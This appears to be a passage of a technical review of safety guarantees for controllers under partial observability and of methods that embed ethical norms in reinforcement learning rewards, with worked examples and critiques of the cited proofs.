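When sensor errors make it impossible to guarantee safety with certainty, a designer can ask for a policy that stays safe forever with a probability above a threshold such as 0.7. Whether such a policy exists then depends on the POMDP's probabilities, and no algorithm can decide this for every POMDP. But Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that if such a policy exists, one with finite memory also meets the threshold.

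The proof uses the beliefs from which some policy can stay safe with certainty. A run that stays safe forever almost surely reaches one of these beliefs. So if a policy is safe with probability above 0.7, it also has a probability above 0.7 of safely reaching such a belief within some fixed number of steps. The new policy copies the old one for that many steps and then switches to one that is certain to stay safe. The new policy needs only finite memory, because there are only finitely many histories of a fixed length and the policy it switches to also needs only finite memory.

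To find such a policy, Chakraborty and colleagues combine a planner with a model checker, a program that calculates exactly how likely a system is to break a rule. The planner samples futures and suggests an action for any given history. A learning algorithm uses these suggestions to build a small controller with a finite number of memory states. The model checker then calculates the controller's safety probability. If it is too low, the checker returns runs that end in a violation, and the algorithm looks for a point where the controller's action differed from the planner's. It corrects the controller there, and the process repeats.

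In one example, a robot moves on a 4×3 grid and sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A controller with four memory states moves the robot right three times, then up and down between two cells of different colours. All three moves to the right succeed with probability $0.9^3=0.729$, after which the robot is safe forever, so the controller meets a threshold of 0.7.

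The model checker only has to examine combinations of a grid cell and a memory state, at most 48 in this case. If the algorithm returns a controller, the safety probability is proven for the model, even if the planner's suggestions were poor. But the algorithm is guaranteed to finish only if the planner's policy meets the threshold and is regular, meaning that a machine with finite memory can reproduce it. A policy that moves whenever "open" readings outnumber "closed" ones is not regular, because the difference between the counts can grow without limit.

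Unlike a shield, this certificate requires correct probabilities. If each move in the example succeeded with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, the robot would reach its safe cells with probability only 0.512. Wrong error rates in the sensor model would also distort the result.

### Barrier functions for beliefs

These methods all require finitely many states. For a robot with a continuous hidden position, *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) represents the belief with a particle filter, which stores thousands of guesses about the state, called particles. Between readings, each particle moves according to the robot's dynamics, with its own random disturbance. After a reading, the filter copies the particles that fit it well and drops most of the others.

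Their safety filter applies a barrier condition to the particles. Suppose there are 2,000 particles, and the robot must stay safe until the next reading with probability 99%. The filter ranks the particles by how close each has come to danger since the last reading and ignores the 19 that came closest. It then changes the proposed action as little as possible to meet the barrier condition for the other 1,981. By the rank argument of conformal prediction, the true state also stays safe with probability at least 99%.

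Over a run with $M$ readings, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is $(1-\bar\delta)^M$, where $\bar\delta$ is the risk allowed between two readings. With a risk of 1% and five readings per second, this probability falls to 60.5% after ten seconds. To limit the overall risk to $\delta$, $\bar\delta$ must be $1-(1-\delta)^{1/M}$. A 99% guarantee over the same ten seconds therefore requires a risk of about 0.02% per interval, and at least 4,975 particles. The published formula for $\bar\delta$ has $\delta$ where $1-\delta$ should be, and in this example it would guarantee only a 1% probability of safety.

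Vahs and colleagues assume that a valid barrier function exists for the case where the state is visible, and that some action meets the condition for all the selected particles. They also assume that a new reading never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. This last assumption could fail in the corridor. The filter might ignore the 1.1% chance that the robot is in cell 6, but a reading that is possible only in cell 6 would raise that chance to 100%. Vahs and colleagues did not observe such a case in their experiments.

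The proof also assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, which is only approximately true of a finite particle filter. The method chooses each action to keep these same particles safe, so they are no longer a fair sample of what the action does to the true state and tend to make the action look safer than it is. This effect is probably small with thousands of particles and only two or three numbers to choose for each action, but the proof does not account for it.

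A wrong sensor model can do more damage. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be beside a wall or out in the open, and its bump sensor reports a bump. If the model gives the sensor a 1% error rate, the calculated chance that the robot is in the open falls to 1%, and a filter set to allow a 1% risk may ignore nearly all of the particles there. If the true error rate is 10%, the real chance is 10%, ten times the allowed risk.

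Avoiding danger is also of little use if the robot never learns where it is. Vahs and colleagues therefore train a second component to gather information. It learns a function that measures how uncertain the robot's position is under the current belief, and chooses actions expected to reduce that uncertainty. They tested the two components together in a task where the robot could measure only its distance from an antenna. The table shows the results of 100 simulated runs.

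| Controller | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| With safety filter | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| With information gathering | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| With both | 95% | 98% | 95% |

Two tree-search planners for constrained POMDPs never reached the goal in this task, partly because they were built for a different objective, limiting expected cost. In a simpler one-dimensional task, the full method succeeded in 99% of runs and the best planner in 56%.

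In a third task, the robot could find its position only by bumping into walls. Vahs and colleagues had to lower the required probability of safety to 90% per interval because the robot would otherwise not have left its starting position. Over 50 readings, this guarantees only about a 0.5% chance of staying safe throughout. The robot stayed safe in 87–97% of runs, depending on the settings, so the theorem explains little of its observed safety.

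They also tried the method on a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. The method used 8,000 particles and updated the safety filter 50 times per second. The platform touched the top wall to narrow down its vertical position, passed through a narrow corridor, and then touched a side wall to narrow down its horizontal position before reaching its goal. Its motion sensor detected the impacts, but its velocity measurements came from an external motion-capture system with added noise.

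### Measuring the estimator's error

Many robots keep a single estimate of their state instead of a full belief. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, measure how wrong such an estimate can be and enlarge the obstacles accordingly. They set the error margin by conformal prediction, as Ma and colleagues did for prediction errors. For calibration, they use 500 runs in which the true state is known, for example from cameras in a laboratory.

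With a 95% target, the margin covers all readings of a new run together, so the guarantee does not weaken with each reading as the particle filter's does. A further correction covers the time between readings.

The method then computes a safety value for the estimate instead of the true state. The estimate does not follow the robot's dynamics exactly, because each new reading also shifts it towards the measured position. The method treats this shift as a disturbance and computes the safety value for the worst case. If the estimate starts in the resulting safe set and the filter always finds an allowed action, the true state stays safe for the whole period with probability at least 95%. This guarantee no longer holds if the filter relaxes its condition when no allowed action exists.

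In the experiment, a simulated vehicle had to pass between round obstacles with a radius of 2 units, using position readings with errors of up to 0.1 in each direction. With an error margin of 0.074, the vehicle stayed safe for five seconds in more than 95% of runs.

This guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, in which the disturbances were random and mostly cancelled out. The safety calculation for the visible system would also allow a steady push of 0.1 units per second squared, but the estimator does not correct its velocity estimate for such a push. After five seconds, the estimate would be off by 0.5 units per second, almost seven times the margin. The vehicle could then hit an obstacle even though every disturbance was within the permitted range.

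The experiment also seems to use too small a bound on how fast the estimation error can change, 0.0146 per second. The estimator adds twice the difference between the measured and estimated positions to its velocity, so a reading that is wrong by 0.1 can change the error at a rate of 0.2 per second. The theorem's assumption therefore does not strictly hold, although with only 0.02 seconds between readings, this makes little difference to the size of the margin.

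Changing the safety filter can change the estimation errors, which changes the margin and therefore the filter again. Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the margin settles. In their example, the robot's actions do not affect the error, so this problem does not arise.

### Learning without a belief

In medical control, even a rough model of the hidden state may be hard to obtain. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict danger directly from recent readings and actions, without computing a belief over hidden states. In one of their tasks, the controller chooses insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. It sees the last 24 minutes of glucose readings and doses, but not meals or how much insulin the body has yet to absorb.

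For every possible dose, the network predicts a risk $\hat\rho$ between 0 and 1. The controller considers only doses with a risk of at most 0.25, or the least risky dose if there are none. Several other networks estimate the dose's long-term value, and the controller combines the highest estimate $Q^+$ with the lowest estimate $Q^-$:

$$Q=(1-\hat\rho)\,Q^+ +\hat\rho\,Q^-.$$

If the estimates range from 4 to 10, a dose with a risk of 0.05 scores 9.7 and one with a risk of 0.25 scores 8.5.

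Over 14 days with ten virtual adults, the method kept glucose in the healthy range 82.0% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a planner that used beliefs. It needed 144 seconds of computation instead of 1,351. However, glucose was dangerously low 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.9% for two methods designed for safety. In a navigation task, the method's average safety cost was 37, compared with 110 for an ordinary learner. Two constrained methods had lower safety costs, 6 and 26, but earned no reward.

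The theory behind the method relies on the very strong assumption that, with enough data, the predicted risk will be close to the true risk for every history and every action. But the true risk may depend on a meal eaten before the 24-minute window, and more data cannot make up for a window that is too short. In addition, the main error bound applies to the estimated values of actions, so it does not directly limit the number of violations.

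Liu and colleagues allow for random sensor errors that average out to zero, but a faulty sensor can err consistently in one direction. If a glucose sensor starts to read 20 mg/dL too high after training, a dangerous level of 65 appears as a healthy 85. The network then underestimates the risk of another dose, and the controller has no separate state estimate that might reveal the mistake.

The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Tensor Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also avoids tracking a belief, but it predicts future readings instead of danger. It describes the agent's situation by the probabilities of the readings that would follow each sequence of actions. It extends this description to continuous readings and actions with kernel methods, which estimate functions by comparing new data with similar past data.

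In their abstract, they promise safety "almost surely", which normally means with probability one. The condition they set out to guarantee is much weaker. With probability $1-\delta$, the expected total risk over a fixed number of steps must exceed its limit by no more than $\epsilon$. Like other limits on expected cost, this condition allows individual runs to end in an accident.

The amount of data required grows only polynomially under an assumption called undercompleteness, which roughly means that different distributions over hidden states produce different distributions of sensor readings. This lets the method infer the risk of the hidden states from the readings. The corridor with two exits violates this assumption at its far end, where the readings are the same whichever exit is blocked.

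Working backwards can also magnify errors in the sensor model. The door's camera reads "open" with probability 0.6 when the door is open and 0.2 when it is closed, so an error of 0.01 in the estimated share of "open" readings changes the inferred probability that the door is open by 0.025. If the camera's two probabilities were 0.21 and 0.20, the same error could change the inferred probability from 0 to 1.

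## Guarantees for ethical constraints in finite environments

Most designs for ethical constraints put an ethical standard before the agent's own goal instead of setting a fixed limit, because obeying every norm may be impossible. The proofs that this works mostly assume a finite environment and a visible state.

### A weight that makes ethical behaviour optimal

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a crowded lobby or take a back corridor. The robot's own return is 10 for the lobby and 7 for the corridor, and its ethical return is −2 for the lobby and 0 for the corridor. Its designer multiplies the ethical return by a weight $w$ and adds it to the robot's own return. The lobby then scores $10-2w$ and the corridor 7, so the corridor is the only optimal route if $w$ is above 1.5. At exactly 1.5 the routes tie, and the robot might learn either.

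Ethical embedding is the search for such a weight. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent an ordinary reward $R_0$ and two ethical ones. The normative reward $R_N$ is negative when the agent breaks a norm and otherwise zero. The evaluative reward $R_E$ is positive when the agent does something praiseworthy and otherwise zero. A policy is ethical if it achieves the highest possible return on both, and ethical-optimal if no other ethical policy has a higher own return. The agent learns from the single reward

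$$R_0+w\,(R_N+R_E).$$

The theorem states that if at least one ethical policy exists, some finite $w$ makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. No ethical policy exists if, for example, a robot can reach an injured person only by entering a private room, because it cannot both help the person and respect the norm against entering.

The proof considers only deterministic policies, because an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy of this kind. Every unethical policy has a lower ethical return than the ethical-optimal policy, so its total return is also lower once the ethical weight passes some threshold, and stays lower as the weight grows. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a largest threshold, and any weight above it makes every unethical policy suboptimal. Neufeld uses a similar result for the agent whose theorem prover checks each action against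 the norms.

Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, describes the aim as designing an environment in which ethical behaviour is in the agent's best interest. The guarantee covers only the rewards, so the agent still has to find the optimal policy and may behave badly while it searches.

### Computing the weight

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game in which garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a wastebasket. It loses 10 ethical points for hitting the other agent and gains 10 for using a wastebasket. Its own reward is 20 for arriving and −1 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.7.

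| Policy | Own return | Ethical return | Weights for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage aside | 4.67 | −5 | Up to 0.52 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Always uses a wastebasket | 0.59 | 2.4 | From 0.7 |

The returns show that the agent that throws the garbage aside arrives in four steps and hits the other agent half the time. The agent that always uses a wastebasket needs six steps. The intermediate policy uses a wastebasket half the time.

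These three policies make up the relevant part of the convex hull, the set of policies that are optimal for some weight. To find it, the researchers adapt convex hull value iteration (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008). This algorithm stores a set of possible pairs of own and ethical return for each state, where ordinary value iteration stores one number. Each update combines the sets of the possible next states, adds the immediate rewards, and drops every pair that is not optimal for any weight.

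Once the hull is known, the weight depends only on the two policies with the highest ethical returns. Here it must be above $(1.43-0.59)/(2.4-1.2)=0.7$. Comparing these two policies is enough because each further unit of ethical return along the hull requires the agent to give up more of its own return than the one before. The step between them therefore has the largest loss per unit of ethical return, and a weight large enough to offset that loss is large enough for every earlier step.

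With a weight of 0.71, a simple learning algorithm settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. But the smallest sufficient weight leaves little room for error. At 0.71, the ethical policy scores 2.294 and the next-best policy 2.282, so a learner that comes within 1% of the optimum might still leave the garbage on the floor half the time. At a weight of 2, the scores would be 5.39 and 3.83. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight because they want to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible.

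### Why finiteness matters

Even a finite environment has infinitely many policies if the agent can act at random. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that the convex hull often contains infinitely many policies. The theorem still holds in this case. If the delivery robot crosses the lobby with probability $p$, its returns are $7+3p$ and $-2p$, and any weight above 1.5 makes this worse than the corridor for every $p>0$.

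The achievable returns in a finite environment form a polygon, or a polytope if there are more than two objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that for such a shape, positive weights on the objectives can single out any Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Because the edges of a polygon are straight, the amount of other return given up for each unit of ethical return is constant along each edge and changes only at the corners.

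A continuous space can produce a curved edge. As an illustration, suppose a robot may exceed walking pace by any small amount $\varepsilon$, which gives it an own return of $7+\varepsilon$ and an ethical return of $-\varepsilon^2$. The ethical policy is $\varepsilon=0$. To make speeding worse than walking, the weight must satisfy

$$7+\varepsilon-w\varepsilon^2<7,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w>\frac1\varepsilon.$$

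An excess of 0.1 requires a weight above 10, and an excess of 0.001 requires one above 1,000. No finite weight is large enough for every $\varepsilon$.

The failure is mild in this case. With a weight of 100, the robot's best choice is $\varepsilon=0.005$, for an ethical return of −0.000025. A larger weight makes the violation smaller but never removes it, which is why researchers aim for approximate embedding in continuous spaces. The problem arises because the harm shrinks faster than the benefit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and not merely because there are infinitely many policies. If the ethical return were $-\varepsilon$, any weight above 1 would prevent the violation. With the original ethical return, a weight above 100 would be enough if the robot could only choose speeds in steps of 0.01, but finer steps would need larger weights.

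In the continuous case, only the weight fails; the instruction "ethics first, then speed" still has a clear answer. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that learn from the priority order directly, without weights. They keep the policies whose return on the most important objective is within some slack of the best, then look among those for the best return on the next objective. With a slack of 0.0001 in ethical return, the robot could exceed walking pace by up to 0.01.

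### Several values in order of priority

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues) extends ethical embedding to moral values ranked in a fixed order. The agent's own goal is included as the value of "achievement", which is not allowed to come first. The ranking is lexicographic, so a policy with a higher return on the first value is always preferred, and lower values only break ties.

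They prove that in a finite environment, positive weights can reproduce any such order. With two values, the weight on the more important one has to exceed the largest ratio

$$\frac{\text{return gained on the less important value}}{\text{return lost on the more important value}}$$

over all policies that fall short on the more important value. For the delivery robot this ratio is 3/2. In a finite environment the smallest possible loss is some positive number, so the ratio has a maximum. With more values, the proof combines all but the most important into one weighted reward and applies the same argument again.

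A linear programme then fixes the weight on achievement at 1 and finds small weights for which the ethical policy scores higher than every other policy on the convex hull by a small margin.

In the main example, a car has to reach its destination (achievement) without hitting pedestrians (safety) or driving over bumps (comfort). Safety comes first, then comfort, then achievement. Each collision subtracts 10 points from the safety return, each bump subtracts 10 from the comfort return, and each step before arrival subtracts 1 from the achievement return. A policy that optimises only achievement has returns of 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety. The ethical policy avoids all bumps and collisions and has an achievement return of 6. The linear programme gives weights of 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a simple learning algorithm then found the ethical policy.

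Safety gets the lower weight despite its higher priority. This is possible because the map has a route without bumps or collisions, so the car never has to choose between the two values. The weights only have to outweigh the time the car could save.

Weights chosen for one map may be wrong for another. At a weight of 0.55, a collision subtracts 5.5 points. If avoiding an otherwise certain collision took six extra steps, hitting the pedestrian would score higher under these weights, ignoring discounting. The theorem would still hold, because it guarantees that suitable weights exist for each environment, not that one set works for all of them.

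Computing the convex hull took almost all of the running time in tests on an artificial grid world with one dimension per value and seven cells per dimension.

| Values | States | Time to compute the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each extra value multiplied the number of states by 7, while the computing time grew by factors of 8, 14 and then 25. Of the 64 combinations of grid size and number of values tested, 13 took more than ten hours. Changing the order of the values takes little time by comparison, because the hull already contains the best policy for every order. Choosing the policy and solving the linear programme took about a hundredth of a second even with seven values. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto,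 Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order affects the car's behaviour.

### Norms that depend on the past

In ethical embedding, a person has to write the ethical rewards by hand, and each reward depends only on the current state and action. Many norms, however, depend on what happened earlier. For example, if a merchant must reach the market before sunset, standing in a field at dusk is a violation only if the merchant has not already been to the market.

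Neufeld and colleagues handle such norms with restraining bolts. An ordinary restraining bolt rewards an agent for satisfying a formula in temporal logic. The normative version uses formulas that describe violations and punishes the agent for satisfying them, because an agent rewarded for complying with a conditional norm could prolong a run to collect more rewards.

The formula for violating the market norm is

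$$\Diamond\big(\text{home}\wedge(\neg\text{market}\ \mathcal U\ \text{sunset})\big).$$

The formula is true if at some point ($\Diamond$) the merchant is at home and then does not visit the market until ($\mathcal U$) the sun sets. Software translates it into an automaton that tracks whether the merchant still has to reach the market. If the sun sets before the merchant gets there, the agent receives a penalty, and the automaton resets so that it can count later violations.

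Adding the automaton's state to the agent's state, as Kalagarla and colleagues do for POMDPs, makes the penalty depend only on the current combined state, but it increases the number of states. For example, a map with 100 states and three norms, each with a three-state automaton, has up to 2,700 combined states (100 × 3 × 3 × 3).

With a separate penalty $r_i$ for each norm, the agent learns from

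$$R(s,a)-\sum_i r_i\,v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 when the agent violates norm $i$ and 0 otherwise. If every state has an action that is best for all norms at once, some policy minimises the violations of every norm. If two norms conflict, the designer ranks them. The ordered version then looks for a policy with the fewest violations of the most important norm, and among those, the fewest of the next. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists in their finite setting, and that with penalties computed from the convex hull and a linear programme, every optimal policy is of this kind.

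"Fewest" here means the lowest expected discounted count. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent will therefore choose two violations ten steps from now, which together count as 0.70, over one violation now.

In one test, the merchant's most important norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to avoid dangerous areas. Every route to the market crossed at least one dangerous area. An agent with only the norm against danger circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area and went around the second, although the path through the second led to more goods. The penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm again has the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant also earns money at the market. Computing the penalties took about two and a half hours.

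Norms can also apply after a violation. Another rule requires a merchant who is attacked in a dangerous area to give up its goods instead of fighting. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only once the agent has failed to avoid danger. A shield that only forbids dangerous areas does not specify what to do inside one. In the test, the environment forced the merchant through the first dangerous area. The merchant gave up its goods there and then avoided the second area.

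The agent learns the values for each norm separately, so an operator can switch a norm off without training again. For example, the researchers forbade cutting wood but allowed it after 15 steps if the merchant had no wood. The agent passed the first tree, cut the second and left the others alone. The original guarantee does not fully cover switching norms this way. The stored values were learned on the assumption that the agent will keep following its old policy, so using them with new penalties amounts to one round of policy improvement. The resulting policy is at least as good as the old one under the new norms, but it may not be the best.

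### Obligations with a probability threshold

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) keep the norm out of the reward. Their agent maximises its return subject to an obligation such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering a hazard first". They express the obligation in a deontic logic, which formalises what an agent ought to do.

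The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the obligation. It visits the states one by one and switches to another permitted action if that gives a higher return. By the theorem, this process ends at a local optimum, a policy that no permitted change in a single state can improve. The proof again relies on finiteness. Every change improves the policy, so no policy occurs twice, and with $A$ actions and $S$ states there are at most $A^S$ deterministic policies.

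In an ordinary MDP, policy improvement of this kind finds the best policy. With the obligation, it may miss it, because whether an action is allowed in one state can depend on the actions chosen in others. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, each with a shortcut that carries a 10% risk of failure, and it must succeed with probability at least 0.85. It can take one shortcut and succeed with probability 0.90, but taking both would lower this to 0.81. The first room's shortcut saves one minute and the second's saves two. If the robot currently takes only the first shortcut, adding the second would break the obligation, and giving up the first would lower its return. To reach the better policy, it would have to change its choices in both rooms at once.

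In tests in a six-state environment, the algorithm did get stuck at a local optimum for both obligations the researchers tried. Occasional random changes helped, but for the harder obligation, the algorithm found the global optimum in only 42 of 100 runs even with the best setting.

The proof also has a gap in the step that is supposed to preserve the obligation. To decide whether an action is permitted, the algorithm assumes that the agent takes it once and then returns to its current policy. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step at its charging station and is obliged to reach a patient with probability at least 0.9. Its current policy always takes it to the patient. The algorithm permits waiting for one step, because the robot could still leave afterwards. But once the algorithm makes "wait" the policy for that state, the robot waits forever and never reaches the patient.

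The test can also be too strict, because it applies the threshold in almost every state, while the obligation applies only at the start of the run. A robot could fail in a corridor that it rarely enters and still succeed with probability 0.9 overall. Recalculating the whole policy's success probability before accepting each change would fix both problems, and the argument from finiteness would still hold.

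When the model is known, a planner can impose an ethical constraint directly. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein's *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* adds a moral principle to the optimisation problem as a separate constraint that a policy either satisfies or violates. One such principle is based on the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. Under it, a car merging into traffic may not do much better or worse than other drivers whose situation is the same apart from specified personal circumstances. The paper calls a system "unrealizable" if no policy satisfies the principle. Otherwise, the "price of morality" is the largest loss of return that the principle causes in any state. The delivery robot's return falls from 10 to 7, so its price of morality is 3.

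In a finite environment, ethical embedding mixes rewards for the task with rewards for ethical behaviour and gives a guarantee, provided that the computed weight is correct. Nashed and colleagues argue that methods that mix the two rewards cannot give guarantees, which is a fair criticism where a designer picks the weight by trial and error.

### Are these constraints moral?

These theorems hold regardless of what the norms are about. If the evaluative reward in the garbage game were positive for hitting people, a large enough weight would guarantee that the agent hit as many people as possible, as early as possible. A critic can therefore say that these are ordinary constraints that have been called ethical.

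Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that we can call an agent's behaviour moral only by reference to a moral standard, which in reinforcement learning most naturally means a separate moral reward function. Many constraint-based designs lack one. Their example is an earlier project that taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The agent learned the constraint from demonstrations, as a reward that mixed game points with penalties for eating ghosts, so there was no separate standard for calling its behaviour moral.

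One reply is to stipulate that certain norms are moral. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that this gives clear criteria, and they note that researchers on normative multi-agent systems often do it. But how well the label "moral" fits then depends on which norms were chosen. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) make a related reply in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They treat deciding which moral theory an agent should follow as an ethical problem, and making sure that the agent follows it as a technical one. Their theorem is about weights, so it addresses only the technical problem.

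Neufeld and colleagues point out that norms have structural features that a limit on average cost lacks. Norms describe ideal behaviour, so an agent can violate them, and they can have exceptions or create new duties after a violation. These features are a good reason to treat norms differently from cost limits, but they do not make norms moral, since parking rules have them too.

Ethical embedding does fairly well by Knoks and Slavkovik's standard because it has separate reward functions for moral values. They still object to the version with several values for two reasons. First, it treats achievement as a moral value, although achievement looks more like self-interest. Second, if achievement ranks above some moral value, training will sometimes teach the agent to put its own goal before morality. The second problem does not affect the garbage game or the car example above, where the agent's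 own goal ranks last.

Knoks and Slavkovik also object to the fixed order of values. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation the promise might matter more than the other person's welfare. A lexicographic order also allows no trade-offs, so the car would drive over any number of bumps to reduce the risk of a collision by one in a billion. Knoks and Slavkovik favour designs that can explain a decision by the reasons for and against it, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) pursues a design based on reasons.

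Another problem is that the definition counts a policy as ethical only if it collects the highest possible evaluative return. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues introduced the evaluative reward to represent acts, such as charity, that they say morality can recommend but not strictly require. In the garbage game, the agent that never hits anyone and uses a wastebasket half the time has broken no norm, but the definition classes it as unethical.

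## Ethical constraints with neural networks and partial observation

Ethical embedding depends on a single weight that makes every unethical policy score worse than the best ethical one. An algorithm can compute this weight in a finite environment with a visible state. If the state is hidden, such a weight may not exist, even in a fully discrete environment.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from a room where someone may be asleep. Entering earns 1 point, and waking someone costs 1 ethical point. At first the chance that someone is there is 50%. The robot's camera always reports "empty" if the room is empty, but it also does so half the time if someone is there. After $n$ readings of "empty" in a row, the chance has fallen to $1/(2^n+1)$. It never reaches zero, so the policy with the highest ethical return is never to enter. To make entering score worse than staying out, the weight must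 satisfy

$$\frac{w}{2^n+1}>1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w>2^n+1.$$

After ten readings the weight must be above 1,025, and after twenty it must be above a million. If the robot can take any number of readings, no weight is large enough. With a time limit the theorem holds again, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, but the required weight still roughly doubles with every extra reading.

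### Approximate ethical embedding

An exact version of ethical embedding for several agents assumes that each agent sees the whole environment and has a best policy that does not depend on what the others do. It also needs a learning algorithm that provably converges, such as tabular Q-learning. *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2024) drops these requirements and uses deep reinforcement learning instead.

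Their test case is a game in which agents gather apples to survive. Some agents are efficient, while others usually fail to pick up an apple and starve without help. An agent loses 1 point for every step before it has enough apples, gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 for each apple it puts in a shared donation box. An agent with enough apples gets an ethical reward of 0.7 for donating and −1 for taking from the box. Donating can therefore give an agent a net gain only if $0.7w$ is more than 1, which requires an ethical weight $w$ above 1.43, even before counting the time donating takes.

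With several agents, the aim of training is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The method first trains the agents with a weight of 10, which is meant to be more than enough, and keeps the result as the reference policy. It then trains them with a weight of 0. For each agent, it calculates the weight at which the two results would score the same, then takes the largest of these weights and adds a small margin.

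For one efficient agent, the reference policy had an own return of −164.65 and an ethical return of 15.33, while the selfish policy had −125.33 and −0.28. The scores tie at

$$w=\frac{-125.33+164.65}{15.33+0.28}\approx2.52,$$

so the next weight to try was 2.6. The agents trained with this weight behaved almost exactly like the reference policy, and the search stopped there.

This game had five agents on a 16×32 grid, and each agent saw only the 9×9 area around it. The exact method had handled two agents on a 3×4 grid, according to *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025). With a weight of 0, the five agents never all survived a simulation. With a weight of 2.6, all five survived in all 1,000 simulations, and no agent took an apple it did not need.

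Even so, Mayoral Macau and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that the method "cannot ensure that the environment is perfectly ethical". They attribute this to replacing a convergent learning algorithm, which the method relies on twice, with a neural network. If training with a weight of 10 ends at a mediocre policy, the reference is not the most ethical policy available. If training with a weight of 2.6 happens to end at an ethical policy, a selfish policy with a higher score may still exist, and other agents trained in the same environment may find it.

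They call the resulting environment "$\epsilon$-ethical", meaning that some set of policies is ethical to within $\epsilon$ and no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating from it. But the algorithm never calculates $\epsilon$. Training a single agent against the others and measuring its gain would give only a lower bound on $\epsilon$.

The formula for the weight is also a heuristic. It compares a world where everyone follows the reference policy with one where everyone is selfish. An agent might prefer the first world and still do best by being the only one in it that never donates. Retraining with the new weight would often reveal this problem, but is not certain to.

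### A search for the weight

The same group revised the method in 2025 in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues). To find the reference policy, they now train the agents to maximise ethical return first and their own return second, instead of guessing a large weight. The group's workshop paper, *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adds that this training uses Lagrange multipliers, which can make policies oscillate.

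A binary search then finds the weight. It starts with the range from 0 to 10 and trains the agents with a weight of 5. If their total ethical return is within 4 points of the reference, the search continues between 0 and 5. Otherwise, it continues between 5 and 10. After six rounds, the range is less than 0.2 wide.

The new games again had five agents, each needing 40 apples, and more than $10^{64}$ states. Efficient agents picked up an apple in 85% of attempts, and inefficient agents in 15%. To test the weights, the researchers trained new agents with a different algorithm, in which each agent learns independently.

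| | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weight found | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| All survive, weight 0 | 10% | 66% |
| All survive, reference policy | 100% | 99% |
| All survive, new agents with the weight found | 100% | 98% |

The search assumes that every weight above some threshold works and every weight below it fails. This is true for a single agent that always finds the optimal policy, because a larger weight can never lower the ethical return. It may be false in a game with several equilibria or when training sometimes fails. If the first run had failed by bad luck, the search would have moved to weights between 5 and 10 and never gone back below 5.

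The test for an ethical policy is also fairly lenient. A policy can pass even if the five agents' total ethical return is 10% to 14% below that of the reference policies, which is about 40 in one game and 29 in the other. Because the test uses the total, extra donations by one agent can offset another agent's thefts from the box.

It also does not account for how the weakest agent fares. In the game with four efficient agents, the inefficient agent's return was −18.1 with the newly trained agents, compared with −7.9 under the reference policy. The efficient agents had learned to gather apples faster, which left fewer for the inefficient one. It still nearly always survived but probably spent longer below the survival threshold.

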